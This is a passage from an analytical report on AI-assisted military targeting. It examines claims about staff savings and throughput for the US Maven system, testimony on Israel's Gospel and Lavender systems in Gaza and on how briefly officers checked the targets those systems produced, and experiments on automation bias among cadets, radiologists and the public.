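People Probasco interviewed estimated that as many as 70 companies were involved. Her team saw several company engineers working alongside soldiers and marines during an exercise. She reported that some firms worked at a loss or before they had a contract, so even the programme's budget understates the labour.

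Some of these omissions don't distort the comparison, because the count of 1,966 in 2003 also left out aircrew and sensor operators. Leaving out labellers, model builders and field engineers does distort it, since the 2003 cell had no equivalent for much of their work. The system moved some of the labour from a military headquarters to companies, where it is no longer counted as targeting staff. However, thousands of units can use one model, so the labour per target may still be much lower. Nobody has published enough data to calculate it.

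These people also know different things. A labeller who draws boxes around lorries in a photograph from another country does not know about tonight's strike on a warehouse and cannot object to it.

The 20 people in the exercise fired at practice targets, so they also did not have to do work that a real campaign requires, such as finding out who moved into a building last year. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command's intelligence staff kept a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list, weaponeers matched bombs to the targets, and other staffs turned the result into a war plan and daily orders. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, a Ukrainian site's summary of reporting by The Economist, describes this process and reports that Maven sped up every stage. Even with Maven, the work occupied several staffs.

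The same article contains a lower estimate of the savings. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, said on a podcast that a classified study had found that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with one-tenth of the people. At that ratio, a headquarters of 2,000 would shrink to 200. O'Callaghan added that the system had improved since. He has an obvious stake in the programme, and outsiders cannot read the study. But if someone so close to it gives a ratio of ten to one for planning a war, a hundred to one is a poor general estimate of what the software saves.

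### Seventy-two seconds

Army leaders hope that units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. In 2025, Whitworth called this a "new vision" that they were trying to meet, but others have since reported it as something the system already does. Sandboxx's article credits Maven with nominating up to 1,000 targets an hour, and Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* attributes a similar present-day figure to Whitworth. Software can also nominate a target much more easily than a person can make a good decision about one.

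If 20 people did reach the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72,000 seconds of working time between them each hour, or 72 seconds of one person's attention for each decision. That is the best case, in which all 20 decide on targets without a break and nobody supervises, answers the phone or fixes the software. If each target needs three people (one to check the image, one to consider the civilians nearby and one to approve), each has an average of 24 seconds.

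The average may mislead, because easy cases take less time than hard ones. If 900 of the 1,000 are tractors that an analyst can dismiss in 20 seconds each, the team spends five hours on them and has 15 hours left for the other 100, or nine minutes for each serious candidate. Nine minutes is enough to open the old file on a warehouse and look at an earlier photograph, but rarely enough to ask another agency to vet the information. How well this works depends on whether analysts can tell which cases are easy. A lorry that the software has wrongly labelled as a rocket launcher may also look easy, and an analyst may accept it in 20 seconds.

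Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that a targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Twenty people working at the faster rate would sign off on 1,600 an hour, so the Army's goal is feasible if it means only getting through the queue. The figures suggest a smaller gain than the slogan does, since work that took 2,000 people would still take 750. However, signing off is only one step, and the software may save more time on collecting data. The figures also describe only one officer and don't include an error rate.

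The Iraq cell worked at a much slower pace. If all 25 of its people were on duty around the clock and handled all 842 time-sensitive and dynamic missions, they had 21 person-hours for each mission. If the 25 covered two shifts, they had half that. Some of the time went on targets they rejected, which the mission count leaves out, and on watching for danger to friendly troops. Even so, the gap between ten hours and 72 seconds is too large for the two teams to have done the same kind of checking. However, the corps has not said that its 20 people ever worked at 1,000 an hour, so the exercise cell may have had much more than 72 seconds.

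### How many targets in a day

Figures for Maven's daily output describe several different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day before language models, 5,000 with them | Targets the system could process | Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media; an unnamed NGA official gave her the same fivefold gain |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | Targets struck | US Central Command, with Maven's help according to CSIS |
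| More than 13,000 in the first 38 days | Targets struck | The White House |

CSIS calls the first day of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which implies a former limit of about 100 targets a day. That is hard to reconcile with the 2003 Iraq war, for which the Air Force's tally lists about 19,900 aim points struck in 30 days, or roughly 660 a day. An aim point is a spot that a bomb is meant to hit, and a large target can have several, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But nearly four-fifths of the aim points came from attacks on enemy forces in the field and support for ground troops, where one aim point may often have been a single vehicle or gun. For 660 aim points to amount to only 100 targets, each target would have needed more than six on average. The old process, with its large staff, was probably faster than CSIS suggests.

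Manson, who has reported on Maven in more detail than most, also cautioned in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command's leaders have told her that they use various AI tools, without naming Maven. The opening day of a planned war also draws on targets that staff have spent years preparing. The first-day total therefore reflects how many aircraft and missiles were ready, as well as how fast the military could find targets.

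The pace later slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House total in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* works out at about 340 a day. If Maven really can process 5,000 a day, aircraft, munitions and commanders' choices must have limited the campaign more than finding targets did.

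So the software did not force anyone to hurry. A team of 20 on duty day and night, handling 340 targets a day, would have on average 84 minutes of one person's time for each. Some hours are busier than others, and the team would also spend time on candidates that commanders never attack. But a headquarters that can process 5,000 targets and strikes 340 could spend much of the spare capacity on checking. The throughput figures don't show whether Central Command did that, which would depend on its orders and staffing.

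### Fewer analysts or more targets?

Evidence of a cut in staff would be a fall in the number of analysts, including contractors, in the same units after they received Maven. None of the officials, researchers and company staff who cite the 20-to-2,000 ratio gives such a count for 2025 or 2026, or names a unit that cut analyst posts because of the software. A fall in total intelligence staff would not be enough evidence, because agencies also cut posts to save money. The number of targets each unit handled would also be needed, since a unit can keep its analysts and still spend far less time on each target.

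The number of people using the system has certainly grown. Whitworth reported 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 a year later is weaker than it looks, because it applies the growth rate of Palantir's platform to Whitworth's figure, which was for "NGA Maven", and Breaking Defense distinguishes the two. Many users do no targeting work, so the number of analysts could be shrinking even as the number of users grows.

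Still, the public evidence suggests that the systems have increased output more than they have cut jobs. The Army says it wants to make a very high number of decisions, and officials advertise speed. Maven replaces nobody when it scans drone video that used to go unwatched. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the armed forces to use such tools more widely, expect the tools to reduce the number of people a process needs, and suggest giving other roles to those no longer needed. They also warn that fast software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a sound judgment takes.

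A cut may also be hard to see because it happens before anyone arrives. The Iraq headquarters nearly tripled in size for the war, adding about 1,300 people. Only about 43 per cent of its staff had formal training for an air operations centre, so many were probably there to meet a temporary need. If a headquarters with Maven called in only 200 extra people for the next war, the other 1,100 would stay in their usual jobs and no permanent post would disappear. If O'Callaghan's one-tenth figure is right, the cut would most likely happen this way.

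Raising a unit's output can affect the people it targets in some of the same ways as cutting its staff, because both can leave less analyst time for each target. If a unit's 30 analysts each work eight hours a day and together handle 60 targets, each target gets four hours of analyst time. If Maven lets the same analysts handle 300 targets a day, each target gets 48 minutes. Cutting the staff to six while keeping to 60 targets also leaves 48 minutes for each. The software may make better use of that time by fetching in seconds what an analyst once spent an hour collecting. But cutting the staff also leaves 24 fewer people who might look at the picture and say that something is wrong.

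## How did the Israeli army generate targets in Gaza, and who checked them?

Some figures are public for how long Israeli analysts spent on each target in Gaza, because soldiers who worked on the targets talked to journalists. No such figures are public for Maven. Nearly all of the soldiers spoke anonymously, since Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. The army disputes much of what they said.

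On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. Israel then bombed Gaza at more than twice the daily rate of any of its four earlier major campaigns there. According to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 11-day war of 2021 it had attacked about 136 a day. Intelligence staff from the earlier wars recalled that, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. To keep bombing for months, the army needed many more targets.

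### Gospel and the target bank

Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank", a list of precise locations of tunnels, weapons and people. According to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the target before it was added.

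In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with the help of AI. A system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines the results of many smaller algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks, and it recommends places to attack. Developers trained one of these algorithms to search thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that militants used to hide the digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank. +972's sources said that Gospel also recommended the private homes of suspected militants, including junior ones.

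Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day. That would be a 730-fold increase. But the army struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken a century to prepare at 50 a year. Unless staff found nearly all of those targets during the fighting, the figure of 50 must be for a slow year or a narrow kind of target, and the real increase was smaller.

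Gospel's 100 targets a day fall well short of the 430 a day that the army attacked in 2023. Some of the rest came from the bank of targets that analysts had built over the years. The army also widened its choice of targets. By its own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army hit these mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The army said that every attack had a legitimate military target.

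The army announced on 2 November 2023 that its Gospel software had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. "Helped" could mean that the software found the target, or only that it added a detail about a place analysts already knew. A soldier who worked in the targets division said they prepared targets from a checklist and had no time to examine any of them deeply. The soldier also said that members of the unit felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

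### One man, from data to bomb

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article for +972 and Local Call, first revealed to the public the Lavender system, which scores people. The article is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described the following process, though the army disputes important parts of it.

Suppose a rescue worker in Gaza City lives in a three-storey house with his wife, his parents and four children. Five neighbours live upstairs. He digs people out of collapsed buildings and has never belonged to an armed group.

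The army starts with surveillance data, which it collects on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers gave software called Lavender information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it learned which features they had in common. Lavender then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can changing phones or addresses often.

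The rescue worker might score highly for several innocent reasons. He is in a WhatsApp group with emergency crews from across the city, and one of its members is a militant. Like many people, he has moved house and changed phones since the bombing began. The UN counted 1.7 million displaced people by late November, so behaviour that might once have distinguished militants had become common, and the software would overrate people like him unless its developers corrected for this. One source who worked with the data science team said the team had included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". Software trained on such examples will tend to flag more civil defence workers.

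Officers set the score a person needed to become a target. A rescue worker who scored 80 would not be a target at a threshold of 85, but would become one if an officer lowered it to 75, even though nobody had learned anything new about him. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days with too few targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept shouting for more. B. also said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that it began to bring up police and civil defence staff when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

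In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that he was a senior member of the military wing, establish where he lived and know when he was there. About two weeks into this war, intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred of the people selected by Lavender, an AI system that identifies suspected militants, and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's results without examining the intelligence behind them. B., an intelligence officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed wings have no women. A male rescue worker selected by mistake would pass this check, as would a militant's son or brother who had been given the militant's old phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed on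 in this way.

An officer then adds the rescue worker's name to a tracking program. One of these programs, "Where's Daddy?", follows thousands of people at once and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters their family home. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add. One said that he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative when the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision. The sources said that the army chose homes because people were easier to find there. As a result, the family was usually home when the army struck, often at night.

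The army also set a limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. Twelve other people live in the rescue worker's house. One source said the limit for a strike on a junior militant in the first weeks was 20 civilians, and another said 15. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then a drop to five, then a rise. A limit of five would rule out the attack while everyone is home, but a limit of 15 or 20 would allow it. An officer whom Abraham calls A. said the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for a limit that high. He said the lawyers had approved a general rule, whereas the old procedure for the target bank had required a lawyer to look at each target.

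Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save its more expensive bombs. It would not strike a junior militant in a high-rise, but it would bring down a low building like the rescue worker's on everyone inside. Officers did not always check in real time that the target was still at home, and several strikes hit houses that their targets had already left.

According to this testimony, several officers would handle the rescue worker's case, each answering one narrow question about his voice, his location or the number of people in his house. None would have to ask whether he fought for Hamas, because the army would already treat his score as the answer.

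### What the army says

In a written reply to the Guardian about these claims, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also said that commanders must weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and do not proceed if the harm would be excessive. It rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

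The reply also pointed out that international law permits attacks on members of an organised armed group whatever they are doing at the time. Officer A. agreed that a Hamas soldier of any rank is a lawful target but objected to the number of civilians the army allowed to die with him.

Much of the reply describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both can be accurate if staff did not follow the rules, or if a commander had approved a shorter check that the army still counted as an independent examination. The statement about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them, and applies a threshold set by staff. He added that people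 make the final decision. +972 and Local Call obtained footage of the lecture. The Jerusalem Post reports that high-ranking officers had said in February 2023 that AI helped them judge whether a target was military or civilian.

A database can contain a score. The army may mean that a score does not identify anyone until an analyst confirms it. If so, the two sides mainly disagree about how much the analyst did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis for the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the tools had served speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

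### What the numbers add up to

Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. This estimate assumes that officers checked everyone on the list and that the others were as quick as B. It covers only the identity check; B. said an examination of the expected civilian harm followed.

B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, fifty would take 17 minutes. If he had done nothing else in an eight-hour day, he could have given each one nearly ten minutes. The Post's sources said about 300 soldiers worked in the "target factory" early in the war. If they had worked only on Lavender's list for eight hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in under eight days. They had plenty of other work, so it would have taken longer. Even so, the 20-second check looks more like a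 choice about where to put effort than a limit set by staffing. Another of Abraham's sources defended that choice. He thought a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, and accepted that some strikes would therefore kill the wrong people.

A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked. This calculation relies on more assumptions than the first.

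- The sample was small. If staff checked 300 people, chance alone would make anything from about 2,400 to 5,000 plausible.
- The staff drew the sample before or at the moment of approval, while 37,000 was the peak figure at a broad definition. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker scores, among whom mistakes should be more common, so the true number at the peak was probably higher.
- The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas. If they counted a civil defence worker as affiliated, the rescue worker would have gone down as a correct result.
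- The check for a male voice would have removed some of the errors, namely the women.

Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza, which +972 reported as about 30,000, allows a rough check of the 10 per cent figure. Even if Lavender had marked every Hamas member, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 people it marked, or 19 per cent, would not have belonged to Hamas. Some of those would have been Islamic Jihad fighters, whom the army also meant to find, and the estimate of 30,000 is uncertain. But the comparison gives no reason to think that 10 per cent was too high.

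These sums do not give a death toll. The army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, including tunnels and towers, so it cannot have bombed most of the 37,000 people marked individually in that time. The limit of 15 or 20 civilians was also a maximum, not a typical toll. Fifteen deaths for each person marked would come to 555,000, almost a quarter of the population. By 11 November, UN data put the number killed at 11,078, less than one for each target attacked, though many targets were empty buildings and many bodies were still under rubble. Strikes on homes were far deadlier than that average. In the first month, 6,120 of the dead came from 1,340 families, an average of more than four per family.

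Judging Lavender fairly would also require the error rate of the older method, which is not public. B., who had himself lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about the soldier, but it would be fairer to compare Lavender with a rested analyst who had two sources and an hour to work.

### Seconds, minutes or hours

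Other outlets repeated Abraham's findings within days, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report drew on the same testimony. Academic descriptions often rely on that testimony too. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) say in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI systems, that information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

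The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, some of whom may also have spoken to +972, and reported a more mixed picture. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. One person said that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male. That person thought cutting the work in half was acceptable in wartime, but that the problem was that staff "sometimes cut all the work".

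In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, a paper that mainly reports an experiment with American cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The only source they cite, Dwoskin's investigation, partly supports them, because a review of three minutes to five hours is incompatible with a universal 20 seconds. But it also contains the account of the male-only check, which matches what B. described. The evidence is more consistent with a process that varied between units and weeks than with one that was always cursory or always thorough.

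Their second point doesn't conflict with the testimony either. According to Abraham's sources, the army accepted a 90 per cent success rate and then dropped the requirement to check each person's file. The look was short because commanders had accepted that level of confidence.

The testimony is inconsistent about dates. Abraham's sources said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One source said that the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. But an officer called E., in the part of the article that the AI Incident Database preserves, said that mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the automatic lists came into use just as the bombing they were meant to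 support was ending. He may have misremembered or seen only his own unit's work. It is therefore unclear how many strikes followed the process in its most automatic form.

Other sources also support the higher limits on civilian deaths. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member. The New York Times reported a limit of 20 in December 2024. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level terrorist. American practice against Islamic State was also much stricter. A US general said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for an attack expected to kill 15.

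A limit restrains a strike only if the estimate it applies to is accurate. A soldier told the Post that his unit used a simple formula for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast, and analysts divided that count by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building turned green and could go to a commander for a decision.

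Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the mast picks up 2,000 phones. Every building then counts as 20 per cent occupied, so the formula would put two or three people in the rescue worker's house, which had 13 residents. But families tend to leave or stay together, so one house in five could be full, including his, and the others empty. The formula also misses small children, who have no phones, and people whose phones have flat batteries. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* later reported, citing two intelligence sources, that the army was still bombing homes with families inside that its records listed as empty or nearly empty. A limit of five or even zero would not have protected those families.

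### Who was left in Unit 8200

Intelligence staff did much of the checking, and their largest unit, Unit 8200, had changed before the war. The unit intercepts communications and ran much of the AI work. Yossi Sariel, who took command in early 2021, had published a book under a pen name in which he called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He predicted that within five years technology could replace 80 per cent of the analysts who specialise in foreign languages.

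Three people told the Post that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders the unit restructured in favour of engineers, cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One of them said that by October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of ten years earlier. The percentages alone don't prove that there were fewer analysts. If the unit stayed the same size, the number of staff outside engineering and technology fell by more than two-fifths, but if it grew by three-quarters, that number did not change. The sources' statement that the unit cut Arabic specialists is better evidence, though they didn't say how many.

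Losing Arabic speakers matters for checking because the software had trouble with Arabic. An internal audit found that some of the army's tools misunderstood important slang. Hamas members used *batikh*, Arabic for "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't tell coded conversations from talk about fruit. A fluent analyst might quickly tell them apart, but only if one were available and had time to do more than check that the voice was male.

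Two former senior commanders also said that the emphasis on technology had weakened a habit of letting low-ranking analysts go over their bosses' heads to warn top commanders. They connected this with 7 October. Before the attack, an experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time. Blaming the AI programme may suit the two critics, since they are former commanders explaining a disaster. Sariel declined to comment. The critics' account concerns a warning about an attack on Israel, but an analyst who doubted a strike would also have needed someone senior to listen.

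Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who wanted to be more careful with the software's suggestions could not identify them. One former official doubted that even the person preparing a report always knew the source.

### What the software changed and what the orders changed

The army's choices and its software changed in the same weeks, so the death toll alone can't show how much each contributed. The testimony helps roughly separate their effects, though the army's denials apply to several rows of the table.

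| | Before the war | Early weeks of the war | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the army would bomb at home | A few dozen senior operatives | Any member of an armed wing | Orders |
| Finding junior members | Nobody tracked them routinely | Lavender scored most of the population | Software |
| Score needed | Not public | Officers lowered it when targets ran short | Orders |
| Evidence beyond the score | Two human-derived items | One, and at times only a male voice | Orders |
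| Knowing when a person was home | Officers followed individuals | Alerts covered thousands | Software |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | None | Up to 15 or 20, at times five | Orders |
| Estimating who was inside | Phone calls and drone footage | Phone signals across a district, in some cases | Both |

Orders determined most of the factors in the table that bear directly on how many civilians could die. The 2021 war supports this. Kochavi said the machine produced 100 targets a day in that war, and the lecturer from Unit 8200 said the system for finding people was first used then. So the army had both kinds of software in 2021 but attacked at less than a third of the later rate, under tighter rules. The comparison is imperfect because the tools had developed by 2023 and the army's aims were far wider after 7 October.

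But the orders would have been hard to carry out without the software. B. said the army did not know who the junior operatives were. The Post reported that a careful human check took up to five hours. At five hours each, 300 people working eight hours a day would need 77 days to check 37,000 names, and they would first have to find the names. Without Lavender, the army could still have loosened its rules and bombed heavily, as it did with the power targets, but it could not have gone after tens of thousands of individuals in their homes within weeks.

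The army told the Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the army briefed on its AI in 2021, argued that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. That could happen if staff spent the time the software saved on checking targets. Mimran, who supports military AI, said it had transformed the pace of targeting but, he thought, not the quality.

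The size of the list also changed what an objection could achieve. An officer called C. said that if something prevented an attack, nobody minded, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. That could spare someone whose identification was doubtful, since an officer under pressure for results lost nothing by dropping the rescue worker and moving on. But the next name came up at once, with the same score and the same few seconds for review. An analyst who objected could perhaps have saved one household, but to reduce the number of strikes, the analyst would have had to persuade whoever set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths.

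## Does a person who approves a machine's target still judge it?

The American and Israeli armed forces both say that people make the final decision about targets. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name was making that decision too, so having a person decide doesn't guarantee careful judgment. Judging a target, rather than just approving it so the process can continue, means forming a view of what it is and whether to attack it, with a real chance of disagreeing with the software. An outside observer may not be able to tell whether a person has done this.

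Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. An analyst can show it by accepting the software's label of "tank" on a tractor, or by missing a real tank because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment, despite evidence that the machine performs better.

Whether a person is showing automation bias or algorithm aversion depends on how good the machine is. Manson told Tech Policy Press that when Maven's first algorithms reached Somalia, the boxes flickered on and off and picked up everything, and the analysts quickly stopped using them. If the algorithms were that poor, the analysts made a sensible decision and were not showing aversion. Someone who accepts 50 boxes in a row shows automation bias if ten were visibly wrong, but has done the job properly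 if all 50 were right.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice when identifying military aircraft. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had only 7 or 10 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft were obscured. In most rounds, after they had answered, a "team member" recommended an answer and they could change theirs. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its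 advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

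The evidence for the top end of that curve is weak because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The outcome also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. They used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail.

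| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of easier rounds where the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Range of uncertainty for that estimate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures are more useful, but they probably still understate how easily bad advice changes a right answer, because people whose first answer was wrong already agree with the bad advice and have nothing to switch. If first answers were right as often as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

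The paper also reports that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent. These figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The advice was correct in about half of the 516 cadet rounds, so if all 229 cases counted as aversion were real rejections, cadets turned down good advice nearly nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who could do the task. The result therefore doesn't show that officers distrust good software.

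The lower rate of automation bias among cadets looks real, but its cause is uncertain. The public scored 52 per cent on practice questions with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap between cadets and the public remained when Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Background in AI had no detectable effect in that model, so the data don't directly support the idea that teaching officers about AI protects them from the bias. The cadets were also volunteers, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues say their design cannot prove that military training made the difference.

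Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The description was unrelated to accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues interpret the switching as well-calibrated trust, and it is reasonable to trust tested equipment more. But an officer who has heard that a system is excellent may give it the same extra trust when snow or jungle has ruined its performance.

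The test also covers only part of the job. Cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, rather than working a night shift, and no superior was waiting for their answers. They could not make errors of omission, because the survey gave them no chance to miss something the software had failed to flag. Most importantly, they had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas on a Maven screen the box is already there when the analyst looks.

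### When the advice is bad

Experiments with worse advice or a different order of events give less comforting results. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which people identified figures as enemies or civilians and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both, even though participants were more willing to change their minds when their first answer had been wrong. They were less willing to reverse a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, which gave civilians some protection.

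A medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues more closely resembles the way a targeting screen presents suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

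The radiologists used a real skill on real images, so their results are more relevant to analysts than those of a quiz about aircraft. But the AI was simulated, it was wrong in almost a third of the later cases, and a mammogram rating has more possible answers than "friend or enemy". The drop would not be the same size in a targeting cell, but there would probably be one, particularly if the cell's first weeks with the software had gone well.

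### "Accept, accept, accept"

This pattern fits the best-known account from the field, Manson's story of the once sceptical artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The story comes from a short summary of her interview on GZERO Media's website. GZERO's description of the programme says more broadly that operators are "increasingly clicking 'accept'", but gives no other example.

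It is unclear from the summary whether the man was in combat or on an exercise, how many items he accepted, or how many were wrong. A careful reviewer would also accept a long run of suggestions if they were good. The account therefore can't establish that he approved bad targets or that most targeters work this way, but it does show that at least one trained soldier noticed he had stopped asking why each item was on his screen. This has some value as evidence because people who have drifted into automation bias don't usually report it.

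In the broadcast interview, PBS's *AI Goes to War* (2026), Manson said more cautiously that the US military would insist commanders make the decisions, but that what lies behind those decisions "risks becoming obfuscated" because the process moves so fast.

A unit could find out whether its reviewers still judge targets by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they reject. Airport security tests its screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Without such a test, a high acceptance rate could mean either that the software is good or that the analysts are tired.

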